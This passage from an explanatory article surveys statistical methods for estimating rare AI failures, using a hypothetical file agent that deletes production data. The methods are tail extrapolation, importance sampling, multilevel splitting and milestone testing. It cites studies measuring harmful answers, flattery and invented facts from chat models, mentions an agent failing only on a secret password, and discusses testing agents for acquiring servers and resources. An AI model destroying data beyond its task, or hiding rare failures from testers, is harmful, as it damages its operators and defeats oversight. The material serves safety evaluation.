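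On 100,000 ordinary market paths, the two networks performed almost identically. The researchers then tested them on 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of option payoffs. The network trained on the direct estimate had an average loss of 17.5 and a largest loss of 114, compared with 10.0 and 84 for the network trained on the fitted tail. The network trained on the fitted tail still did better when the researchers reduced the training set from 400,000 paths to 50,000.

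If no threshold passes a statistical test of fit, the method sensibly uses the direct estimate for training instead. But Pérez Mendoza and Godin stress that passing the test doesn't prove the tail is generalized Pareto.

The experiment's training data also included many jumps. About 2.5% of paths in the simulated market contain one, so even the smallest training set had more than 1,000 such paths. The experiment shows that a fitted tail can make better use of scarce extreme losses, but it doesn't test what happens when the cause of the worst losses is missing from the data.

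### Failures that leave no trace in the fit

Extrapolation requires a severity measure that takes a range of values. If the file agent's testers record only whether a run deleted production data, every failure scores 1 and every other run scores 0. No threshold then gives a range of excesses to fit, and if no run failed, there are no excesses at all. The testers could instead measure something that might lead to a deletion, such as how many production files the agent listed as possible duplicates, but this assumes that deletions come from an extreme version of that behaviour and not from a misread folder name or a mistyped command.

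The same problem arises even when severity varies. The two agents in the earlier example behave identically except that agent B suffers a huge loss on one task in 100,000. A test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing that loss, in which case both agents yield the same 20 excesses, ξ and quantile plot. With ξ = 0, the testers would predict a once-in-a-million loss of 6 gigabytes for each agent. But if agent B's rare mistake wipes all 10,000 gigabytes it can reach, the company should expect about ten such losses in a million tasks. No threshold or check of the fit could reveal the difference, because the two data sets are identical. The confidence interval for ξ doesn't account for this error either, since it assumes that a single generalized Pareto tail continues beyond the data.

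This is consistent with the theorems, which describe the far end of an agent's loss distribution. For agent B, that end consists of the rare mistake, but the testers fitted the routine losses below it. They would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, and about 2 million to expect the 20 examples that a fit requires.

Forecasts from elicitation probabilities have the same weakness. If one query in 100,000 belongs to a type that nearly always produces the behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries will probably contain none of that type, and the ten highest scores will come from ordinary queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They drew their test and deployment queries from the same generator, so a separate type of query is less likely than it would be among real users.

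Extrapolation is most reasonable when the same process produces both small and large losses. If the file agent sometimes misjudges which old drafts are safe to delete, the resulting losses may well range smoothly from a few megabytes to several gigabytes. Deleting the wrong top-level folder is a different process, and testers can't estimate how often it happens from the sizes of the draft losses. They can't detect such processes from the fitted curve, but they can look for them by reading transcripts and checking permissions.

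A fitted tail is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If plausible values of ξ imply losses the company couldn't survive, it has good reason to restrict the agent's access before deployment. If they imply only small losses, up to 0.30% of runs could still lose more than 2 gigabytes (the 95% bound), and those runs could lose everything the agent can reach.

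## Importance sampling for rare failures

In importance sampling, testers alter the agent or its scenarios so that failures become common, whereas extrapolation uses ordinary runs. To estimate the original failure rate, they divide each failure's weight by how many times more likely the alteration made it.

### The reweighted estimate

Let P(y) be the probability that the original agent produces a particular run y, and let c(y) equal 1 if that run is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure probability p is the sum of P(y)c(y) over all possible runs. The testers draw their runs from a proposal distribution Q, chosen to make failures common. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

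p = Σ P(y) c(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × c(y).

The ratio w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is the importance weight. The right-hand side is the average of w(y)c(y) over runs from Q, so the estimate from n such runs is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) c(yᵢ).

Suppose the file agent types a fatal delete command in one run out of 1,000, and an altered version types it in half of its runs. Each altered run with the command then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 500 of 1,000 altered runs contain the command, the estimate is 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.001, which is the original agent's true failure rate.

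The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals p, as long as Q gives some probability to every failure the original agent could produce. Its variance is

Var(p̂) = (1/n) [Σ Q(y) w(y)² c(y) − p²].

Yang and colleagues split this variance into two parts. Let r be the share of proposal runs that fail, and let D be the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by the square of their average. Then

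Var(p̂)/p² = (1/n) [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

The first term is large when failures are scarce under the proposal, and the second is large when their weights are uneven. Both are zero for the ideal proposal, Q\*(y) = P(y)c(y)/p, which produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original agent. Every run would then have weight p, so a single run would give p exactly. But building this proposal requires knowing p, so testers can only approximate it.

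Even a rough approximation can save many runs. Suppose the file agent deletes production data once in a million runs, and an altered version does so in half of its runs, with all the failing runs weighted equally. The estimate from 1,000 altered runs then has a standard error of about 3% of the true value. Ordinary testing would need about a billion runs for the same precision.

The usual check on uneven weights is the effective sample size,

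(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. If nine failures have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 11, the ten failures have an effective sample size of 3.1.

### Weights over a whole agent run

The probability of an agent's run is the probability of the scenario, times the probability of each action given everything before it, times the probability of each result given the action. If testers alter only the agent, the scenario and result terms are the same in P and Q. They cancel, even if nobody knows their values, which leaves

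w = Π π(aₜ | hₜ) / π′(aₜ | hₜ).

Here aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is the history before it, and π and π′ are the action probabilities of the original and altered agents. Each action is a string of tokens, so each ratio is a product of token probability ratios. Angell and colleagues give a similar formula for conversations, in which the probabilities of the simulated user's replies cancel.

The cancellation requires an unchanged environment. If the testers also make commands time out more often, the weight must include the ratio for each timeout. They can calculate that ratio when they control the timeout rate in both versions, but not for a live website.

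Multiplying many ratios makes the weights unstable. Under the proposal, the average ratio at each step is 1, but the average of its square, the second moment, is larger than 1 whenever the two agents differ. Suppose the second moment is 1.01 at every step, whatever happened earlier. This is about what results from turning a 50:50 choice into a 55:45 one. Over 1,000 steps, the second moment of the whole weight is

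1.01^1,000 ≈ 21,000.

A typical run then has a weight of about 0.007, and a few very rare runs have weights large enough to bring the average weight to 1. Roughly 21,000 of these weighted runs give as much information about an average as one ordinary run.

The failure estimate uses only the weights of failed runs, but these vary in the same way as the weights of all runs if the altered steps are unrelated to the failure. A good proposal therefore leaves most steps unchanged. If it alters 10 steps instead of 1,000, the second moment of the weights is only 1.1.

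### Changing the scenarios

Testers can avoid the long product by changing only the scenarios, not the agent. The weight is then the scenario's probability in ordinary use divided by its probability in the test.

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to test a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that rarely fell. They trained a second network to predict failure from the starting condition (the shape of the track or the position of the body). The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the predictor on failures of weaker versions recorded earlier in training. To choose each test, they drew an ordinary starting condition and accepted it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure.

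Suppose starting condition x normally occurs with probability P(x), is sampled for testing with probability Q(x), and leads to failure with probability f(x). The variance of the estimated failure rate depends on the sum of P(x)²f(x)/Q(x), which is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). The square root appears because a starting condition doesn't fully determine the outcome. Relative to how often each normally occurs, a condition that always leads to failure should therefore be sampled 10 times as often as one that leads to failure 1% of the time, even though it is 100 times as likely to lead to failure.

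The researchers counted how many runs each method needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. For the car, their method needed 750 runs and ordinary testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, their method needed 15,000 and ordinary testing needed 510,000, more than the roughly 300,000 used to train the agent. They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 saved versions of the humanoid. In ordinary testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the researchers could not choose among them. The guided test picked a version over three times as reliable.

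This works only if the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its weaker predecessors. If the predictor wrongly marks a dangerous condition as safe, the test will rarely include it, and the estimated failure probability will usually be too low. As a partial safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running an ordinary test in parallel and using its result if it finds several failures. The parallel test at most doubles the number of runs.

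#### The cross-entropy method

Another way to build a proposal is to learn it from the agent's own failures, in rounds. The cross-entropy method searches a chosen family of distributions for the one closest to the ideal proposal Q\*, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied it to school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Their procedure begins with every value equally likely:

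1. Draw a batch of problems and record which ones the model gets wrong.
2. Give each wrong answer its importance weight, P/Q.
3. For each blank in the problem, calculate the weighted share of failures that contain each value.
4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares and return to the first step, for ten rounds in total.
5. Mix the result with the original distribution, which gets a share of 10% to 50%, so that no weight becomes too large.

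The method worked because the models' mistakes clustered. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of its failures involved the fraction 2/7. The other two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, each had problems where one value accounted for over 80% of the failures.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on one problem template, when the majority vote of 16 answers counted as the model's answer. The saving on that template fell to 2.75-fold with eight answers and close to nothing with four. On other templates, no saving exceeded about 17-fold, and a few were slightly negative. Voting removes random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes consistently, which are easier to target. A file agent that acts on its first answer takes no vote, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to be less effective without one.

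They had already run the models on the full set of about 100,000 problems per template, so they could check how often their 99% confidence intervals contained the true failure rate. They reported savings only for settings that passed this check. Someone testing for a rare failure wouldn't have the full set of results, so they wouldn't know which settings to trust.

The method also cannot update its proposal from a batch that contains no failures. For a failure that occurs once in a million runs, even the largest batch in this study, 100,000 problems, would contain no failures about 90% of the time. Uesato and colleagues decided against the method for this reason.

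#### Using the model's internal scores

Even when no failure has occurred, a model's internal scores may show which inputs come closer to causing one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's first choice. They used eight kinds of random text, such as Python code and Spanish words, and for each kind chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They computed the reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion runs per model and kind of text, and gave each estimation method a budget of 65,536 runs.

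Two of the methods used importance sampling. Both calculated how replacing an input token would change the target token's score, then favoured inputs that raised it. One treated each input position separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens that together raised the score, and it did better on the larger models.

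The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. The simpler one fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The more complex one split the activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated them as independent and recombined them in every pair, which turns n real samples into n² synthetic ones. It did better than the simpler method but worse than both importance sampling methods.

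Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. Treating the hashes as random would give the right probability. An agent that fails only on a secret password would pose a similar problem, since testers could estimate how rarely the password occurs without being able to find it.

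The comparison makes all four methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because the researchers adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the known answers for other tokens. Testers of a real agent would have no known answers to fit a curve to.

### Changing the agent's choices

When the scenario is fixed, failures can only come from chance in the agent's own output, so the proposal has to be an altered agent. Angell and colleagues built such proposals for 313 harmful requests they had put to safety-trained models 10,000 times each. Across five models, this repeated sampling had raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer by a factor of 6 to 60. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Some harmful answers appeared only after thousands of samples, and brute-force sampling took 3.13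 million answers per model.

The researchers used an altered copy of each model, which refused less often, as the proposal. It had three settings: the strength of the alteration, how much to blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, and how many tokens the copy wrote before the original model took over. The handover keeps the importance weights stable because every token ratio after it is exactly 1. The researchers used the cross-entropy criterion on a tenth of the requests to pick the best combination of settings from a fixed grid, then used that proposal for all the requests.

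With 1,000 samples per request, the weighted estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^-4. It also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, each tested with 20 leading but harmless questions. The advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

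This evidence doesn't extend far below 10^-4, because 10,000 ordinary samples will usually miss anything much rarer. The researchers also excluded from the comparison any requests that produced no harmful answers in the ordinary samples. For one request to Phi-4, the weighted estimate was 5 × 10^-12, while for a harmless-looking rewording it was 1.5 × 10^-3. Ordinary sampling can check the second figure but not the first, which might be so low only because the proposal didn't sample the way Phi-4 usually reaches a harmful answer.

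The judge's errors also limit how small a probability the method can estimate. Angell and colleagues used a language model to decide which answers were harmful, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimated probability of a harmful answer will stay near 10^-4 even if the model never gives one. More efficient sampling would then only give a more precise estimate of the judge's error rate.

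#### Training a proposal without any failures

Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to serve as the proposal, without needing any examples of the failure. Instead of training on the failure itself, they use a substitute score that the copy can improve from the start. For the file agent, this score could be the probability that the model gives to a delete command at each step. Not every delete command destroys production data, but making these commands more common should make the disaster more common too.

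Training on that score alone would produce a copy that always fails in the same way, so its importance weights would be useless for other kinds of failure. The researchers therefore add a per-token penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. They strengthen the penalty when the effective sample size falls below a target and weaken it when the sample size rises above the target. After training, they freeze the copy, draw new runs from it and compute each run's exact importance weight.

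They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, and on a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. In most cases, the event was the appearance of a particular rare token in a short text. This gave them reliable reference answers, because they could read off the model's probability for the token at each position, whether or not the model wrote it, and so measure probabilities as low as 10^-9 without waiting for the event.

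For 50-token texts and events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the trained copy needed about 1,100 runs to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Training the copy took another 38,400 runs and further computation. Including training, the method used on average about 950 times less computation than ordinary sampling at this accuracy, and over 800 times less for every text length and accuracy level plotted for GPT-2 Small. With 128 runs after training, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10^-7 were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

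The savings in computation were much smaller for more complicated events. When the text had to contain three particular words in any order, the largest reduction in computation, including training, was 11-fold. Training wasn't worthwhile for events common enough to sample directly. Estimating the probability of one sequence of words, which was 0.26%, took about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

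The single-token events were also unusually favourable because the substitute score was almost the same as the event. Choosing a score is harder for an agent. Yang and colleagues explain that a score that is too broad only wastes runs, but one that is too narrow can lead the copy away from some kinds of failure entirely. Each trained copy also covered only one prompt and one event, so the file agent's testers might have to train 100 copies for their 100 scenarios.

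### A small error bar around the wrong number

Suppose the file agent can destroy production data in two ways. In one run per million, it types a delete command for the wrong folder. In nine runs per million, it overwrites an old file by moving a new one with the same name onto it. Its total failure probability is therefore 10^-5. The testers train a proposal on the probability of delete commands, and half of the proposal's runs end in a wrong deletion.

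In 1,000 proposal runs, the testers see about 500 deletions, each with a weight of 2 × 10^-6. They report a failure probability of 10^-6 with a standard error of about 3 × 10^-8. Their 95% interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.06 in a million, but the true probability is 10 in a million, so the company would have about ten disasters in its million tasks instead of the one it expects.

The testers would see no sign of a problem in the results. All 500 failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 500, the maximum possible. But effective sample size measures only how evenly the proposal covers the failures that were found. Drawing another 1,000 runs from the same proposal would probably narrow the interval around the same wrong estimate.

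The estimate is still unbiased, since it averages exactly 10^-5 over all possible tests, but a single test is unlikely to come close to that value. Half of the proposal's runs now end in a wrong deletion, so suppose overwriting becomes half as likely as before, at 4.5 × 10^-6 per run. About 99.5% of tests with 1,000 runs will then contain no overwritten file and will give an estimate of roughly 10^-6. In the other 0.5%, one overwritten file, with a weight of 2, adds 0.002 to the estimate and makes it about 200 times too high.

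An unbiased estimate gives a lower bound on the failure probability, but not an upper bound. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that can't be negative exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound, even with a poor proposal. If the weighted estimate of the file agent's failure rate is 1%, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 0.05%. An estimate of one in a million gives no comparable assurance that the true rate is low.

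### From an estimate to an upper bound

To get an upper bound, testers have to limit how large a weight could be, including the weights of failures they haven't seen. The standard way is a defensive mixture. Before each run, the testers use the altered agent with probability α and the original agent with probability 1 − α. The mixture produces every run at least 1 − α times as often as the original agent does, so no weight can exceed

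W = 1/(1 − α).

The random choice between the two agents has to apply to whole runs. Blending their probabilities at each token, as Angell and colleagues did, limits each token's ratio, but the limit on the product of these ratios grows exponentially with the number of tokens. With an equal blend, the limit is 2 for one token and 2^100 for 100 tokens.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to derive an upper bound. Let V be the sample variance of w(y)c(y), and let β be the permitted chance of error. With probability at least 1 − β,

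p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)).

The first two terms depend on what the testers saw, and the last allows for what they might have missed. Suppose the file agent's testers use the original agent for half of 1,000 runs, so W is 2, and again estimate a failure probability of 10^-6. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 1.7%, so the bound is about 17,000 times the estimate. It is also nearly six times the 0.30% bound that 1,000 ordinary runs without a failure would have given. Unlike the error bar, though, it correctly allows for the overwritten files.

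A better formula could lower the 1.7%, but not by enough to matter here. If the altered agent never produces a certain kind of failure, only runs of the original agent can reveal it. With 500 clean runs of the original agent, the bound on that kind of failure is 0.60%. To lower it to one in a million, the testers would still need 3 million runs of the original agent, in addition to the runs of the altered agent.

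The weighted bound is more useful when failures are common enough that ordinary testing would find some but measure their rate poorly. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated car that brakes behind another car. They started from a set of speeds and distances that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that could brake at only 3. The collisions clustered near the edge of the set, where a learned model could locate them. The gap between the weighted bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of runs, compared with 1/√n for the ordinary binomial bound. Quadrupling n therefore cut the gap to about a quarter rather than a half.

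To get a low bound from few runs, testers need to know where failures can't happen. Suppose file permissions prevent the agent from changing production data except in tasks with administrator access, and company records show that one task in 1,000 has it. The testers can then run only administrator tasks, each with a weight of 0.001. After 1,000 independent clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the overall failure probability is 0.001 × 0.30%, or 3 in a million. This thousandfold improvement comes entirely from the permissions, so the bound is wrong if they let the agent change production data in any other task.

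DNV, an assurance company that took part in the research on certifying safe starting conditions, lists the other assumptions behind such a bound in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The simulator has to resemble the real system closely enough, and the distribution used to calculate the weights has to match ordinary operation. For the file agent, meeting the second assumption requires knowing how often employees will assign each kind of task. If administrator tasks are actually three times as common as the records suggest, the bound should be three times as high.

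### Who can use these methods, and on what

The methods require very different kinds of access to the agent.

| Study | What the testers reweight | Access they need | Systems they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Starting conditions | Ability to run the agent, and failure records from weaker versions | Simulated car and humanoid |
| Kim and colleagues | Names and numbers in a problem | Ability to run the model | Three small language models, on maths problems |
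| Wu and Hilton | Random input text | Model weights | Language models with one to four layers |
| Angell and colleagues | The model's answer | Model weights | Five small chat models, single answers |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's text | Model weights, and computation for training | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, up to 50 tokens |

To reweight an agent's choices, testers need the probability that each version gave to every token in the run. That includes any hidden reasoning before an action, because the probabilities of those tokens are also multiplied into the weight. The probabilities must reflect the deployed agent's temperature and any cut-off for unlikely tokens. An outside tester who receives only text from a commercial service can't calculate the weights. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the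 model's answer, which a developer could grant without releasing the model.

Outside testers can still reweight scenarios if they know how common each kind is in ordinary use. This helps when failures are more likely in some scenarios than in others. If the agent has the same small chance of typing the wrong command in every scenario, no choice of scenarios will make that failure more common.

None of these experiments reweighted the actions of a language-model agent that runs commands and reads the results. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for longer conversations but, because of limited computing power, tested neither. If the file agent takes 40 steps and writes 250 tokens at each, each run has 10,000 tokens, 200 times as many as the longest texts in Yang and colleagues' experiments. With a second moment of 1.01 per token, the weight for a whole run would have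 a second moment of about 10^43. A usable proposal would have to alter the agent at only a few decisions, such as the choice of which folder to clear, and sample the other tokens from the original model. The testers would need to know in advance which decisions can lead to disaster, and if they left any out, they could miss a failure like the overwritten files.

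## Splitting a rare failure into stages

Multilevel splitting copies the runs that have come closest to failure and, unlike importance sampling, leaves the agent and its scenarios unchanged. Suppose the file agent has to take several bad steps before it deletes production data. Testers can pause the runs that have taken the first bad step, restart many copies from that point, and count how many take the second. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the method to the 1950s, when researchers used it to study particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules.

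### Levels, survivors and restarts

The testers need a score that shows, at any moment, how close a run has come to failure. They choose a series of rising levels of this score, the last of which is failure itself. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, describe the procedure for simulated wireless networks:

1. Start M runs from the beginning, and stop each one when it reaches the first level or ends.
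2. Count the survivors, meaning the runs that reached the level, and save the state of the simulation at the moment each one did so.
3. Draw M saved states at random, with repeats allowed, and restart a run from each using new random numbers.
4. Stop each restarted run when it reaches the next level or ends. Then go back to the second step, until the runs have reached the last level.

If Sₖ of the M runs at stage k survive, Sₖ/M estimates pₖ, the chance that a run at that stage reaches the next level. The failure probability is the product of these chances, so the estimate is

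p̂ = (S₁/M) × (S₂/M) × … × (S_K/M).

When the restarted runs are independent, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is approximately

Σ (1 − pₖ) / (pₖM).

Suppose the file agent deletes production data once in a million runs, and the testers find six levels, with a 10% chance that a run reaches each level from the one before. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative variance is 6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.054. Its square root, the relative standard error, is about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision, while splitting needs 6,000, of which 5,000 are partial runs that start from a saved state.

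The number of stages matters less than how evenly they divide the difficulty. With the same 6,000 runs, the relative error is 82% for two equal stages, 39% for three, and 23% for either six or twelve. But if runs have a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing one of the six stages, and the other five share the remaining difficulty equally, the error rises to about 100%. There is also a 37% chance that no run passes the hard stage, which makes the estimate zero.

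Testers rarely know in advance where to put the levels. In adaptive splitting, they set each level after seeing the scores, so that a fixed share of runs, such as the top tenth, survives. The only extra work is sorting the scores. Cérou and Guyader proved that, with enough runs, this method is as precise as using fixed levels in the best possible positions.

### Restarting an agent

Splitting needs a simulator that can resume a run from a saved state. For the file agent, that state includes the disk, all the text the model has read and written, the simulated colleague's memory and any command still in progress. The model's weights don't change during a run, so testers can restore the model just by giving it the same text again. They can't restore a live website or an outside service to an earlier state.

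Researchers have already restarted language-model agents in this way, though their purpose was to find where failed runs had gone wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 107 failed runs by two coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, rebuilt the intermediate states, and restarted the agents from them to estimate the chance of success from each step.

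The restarted runs also have to continue independently. If the testers reuse the rollout seed and hold everything else fixed, every copy will repeat the run it came from. Even with new random numbers, copies of one run share its history. If a surviving run has already misread a folder name, all its copies start with that misreading and may go on to make the same mistake.

Copies of the same run share a history, so their outcomes can be correlated, as they can when testers repeat a scenario. In the six-stage example, about 100 runs survive each stage, and the testers make about ten copies of each. If the copies' outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 restarted runs give only as much information as about 182 independent ones, and the relative error of the final estimate rises from 23% to about 50%. Cérou and Guyader show that shared histories can only add to the variance given by the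 formula for independent restarts.

In bad cases, nearly all the copies come from the same few runs. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) describes simulations of a system that could move between two states through either of two channels. In one test with a poorly chosen score, all 20 final copies descended from only two of the original runs. Testers should therefore report how many original runs have descendants at the last stage. Repeating the whole procedure several times gives a more realistic measure of error than the formula does.

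### A score that rises before the failure

Choosing the score is usually the hardest part. López and Azarbahram require that it rise, on average, as a run gets closer to failure, and early enough to give warning. It doesn't have to rise steadily in every run. For a wireless network, the backlog of undelivered data is a natural choice. For the file agent, the testers might count the production files on the agent's deletion list.

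The ideal score is the probability that a run will fail from its current state. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) found that with this score, the variance always stayed close to its ideal value, while a simpler score could produce a much higher variance. But testers who could calculate the ideal score wouldn't need splitting, because its value at the start of a run is the failure probability.

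Reading transcripts may not be a good way to choose the levels. Shen and colleagues had four leading language models mark the step at which each unsuccessful run went wrong. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's measured chance of success did not drop, and the models named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. Testers who choose levels by judging which steps look dangerous should use restarts to check that those steps raise the chance of a deletion.

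Testers can also learn a score from data. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a predictor that estimates early in a run whether a coding agent will fail its task. To measure progress, the researchers replayed the agent's commands and tested its unfinished fixes. They trained the predictor on one model's runs, and it also worked on three other models without retraining. But deletions of production data are too rare to provide as many training examples as failed coding tasks do.

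In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn a score from a network's internal representations by measuring how close an input lies to known failures. On misread images of handwritten digits, this score reduced the average error 400- to 500-fold compared with a traditional score. They then estimated how often users would get a language model to break its safety rules, for populations with different shares of malicious users. When at least one user in 1,000 was malicious, the estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the agreement doesn't show that the method is accurate to 2.6%.

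The method needs labelled failures to build the score. In the language-model experiments, the researchers also used labelled data to correct the final estimate. They multiplied it by the score's precision (the share of flagged cases that were real violations) and divided it by the score's recall (the share of real violations that were flagged). The file agent's testers have no failures to label. They could plant some, but planted failures may not resemble real ones.

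Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the estimate is likely to exceed the true probability, even if testers stop after an early level. Like the Markov bound for importance sampling, this gives a lower bound on the failure probability, but the company needs an upper bound.

A score that misses one route to failure causes the same error as a proposal that misses it. A score that counts only files on the deletion list won't rise when the agent overwrites a production file, which caused nine of every ten disasters in the earlier example. The testers would again estimate about one in a million instead of ten in a million, and their first 1,000 runs would have only a 0.9% chance of including an overwritten file.

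The company can reduce this risk by building the levels into its software. Suppose the agent cannot change production data without first passing three checks in order, and 10% of runs at each stage pass the next check. If 1,000 runs restarted from the third check produce no failures, the 95% bound is about 0.1³ × 0.30%, or 3 in a million, before allowing for uncertainty in the first three stages and for shared histories. Plain testing would need about a million clean runs to reach the same bound. As with the administrator tasks, the improvement depends on the software blocking every other route.

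### Splitting inside a neural network

An image or a piece of text has no intermediate moments from which to restart. Testers can still use splitting by making small random changes to copies of the surviving inputs and rejecting any change that takes a copy below the current level. With enough changes, the copies spread out and become nearly independent.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied this form of splitting to neural networks. One of their tests checked 500 required properties of a small network that predicted whether two cars would collide. Exact verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of them. The score measured how close an input came to a violation. With 10,000 inputs per level, splitting found violations of all 172 properties, usually in about 3 seconds per property. Plain sampling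 with 10 billion inputs took about 3 minutes per property and found no violations for the eight properties where they were rarest.

The estimates matched those from plain sampling where violations were common enough to compare. They became biased when there were too few random changes between levels, and larger inputs needed more changes. Adaptive splitting would continue forever if a violation were impossible, so Webb and colleagues stopped when the estimate fell below a chosen threshold and reported zero. A reported zero therefore means that a violation is too rare to matter, though it may still be possible.

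Text is harder to change gradually, because replacing one word can alter everything the model does next. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) therefore apply splitting to the model's activations just before it chooses a token, instead of to its input. The splitting score is the model's score for the target token minus its highest score for any other token, so the event occurs when the splitting score reaches zero. They fit a probability distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, then use it to guide the random changes so that the copies stay close to typical activations.

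They tested the method on the small models and rare tokens from Wu and Hilton's study, and compared it with that study's two importance sampling methods and the more complex of its two extrapolation methods. Without the original study's adjustment to known answers, the importance sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens because the search found no input that produced them. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased than extrapolation, although its errors varied more from token to token.

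Which method did best depended on the cost of an underestimate. To compare methods even when some estimates are zero, Parulekar and Liu score an estimate p of a true probability q by

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor receive about the same penalty. On this measure, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model.

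At α = 2, the ranking reversed, and extrapolation did better than splitting because it usually erred on the high side. If ε is negligible, the penalty at this α for an estimate ten times too low is 4.8 times the penalty for one ten times too high. For errors of a factor of 100, the ratio is 26.

Parulekar and Liu conclude that someone auditing for catastrophes may prefer the method that overestimates. That is reasonable if the only choice is between the two raw estimates. But the overestimates come from treating parts of the activations as independent when they may not be, not from a deliberate safety margin. A company therefore couldn't assume that the method would also overestimate for a new model or kind of failure.

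The splitting method has its own bias, which more computation can't correct. Even perfect sampling would give the event's probability under the fitted distribution, which isn't quite the real distribution of activations. The fitted distribution allows for heavy tails but treats the rescaled coordinates as independent. Some estimates, most visibly for hexadecimal text, were far too low, and the researchers traced these errors to the fitted tails rather than to too few random changes. The sampler may also reach activations that no actual text would produce, and more computation can't correct that either.

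The experiments covered single tokens in models with at most four layers, using input sequences of independently drawn tokens. The file agent's failures depend on long runs of text, commands and results, so its testers would still have to restart whole simulations.

### Testing milestones separately

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities use a simpler version of the same idea. In their tests, the dangerous outcome is the agent succeeding at a task, such as setting up its own servers and acquiring resources. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) credits Phuong and colleagues with introducing the milestone method in 2024. Evaluators divide a task into ordered milestones, prepare a starting state for each, and run the agent a few times from each state. They then multiply the success rates to estimate the agent's chance of completing the whole task, even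 if it never does so from start to finish.

On a four-milestone task that involved implementing a research paper, two early Gemini models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues reported that the chance of completing the whole task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700, the upper end of a one-sided 97.5% Bayesian interval with a uniform prior for each milestone.

Højmark and colleagues found that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks, because the product counts only the route the evaluators planned. An agent may complete the milestones in another order, skip one, or find a solution that uses none of them. Underestimating a dangerous capability is more harmful than overestimating it. The method is safest when the task requires the milestones to be completed in order, just as splitting is safest when the company's software forces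 every deletion through the same checks.

#### What an unsuccessful attempt erases

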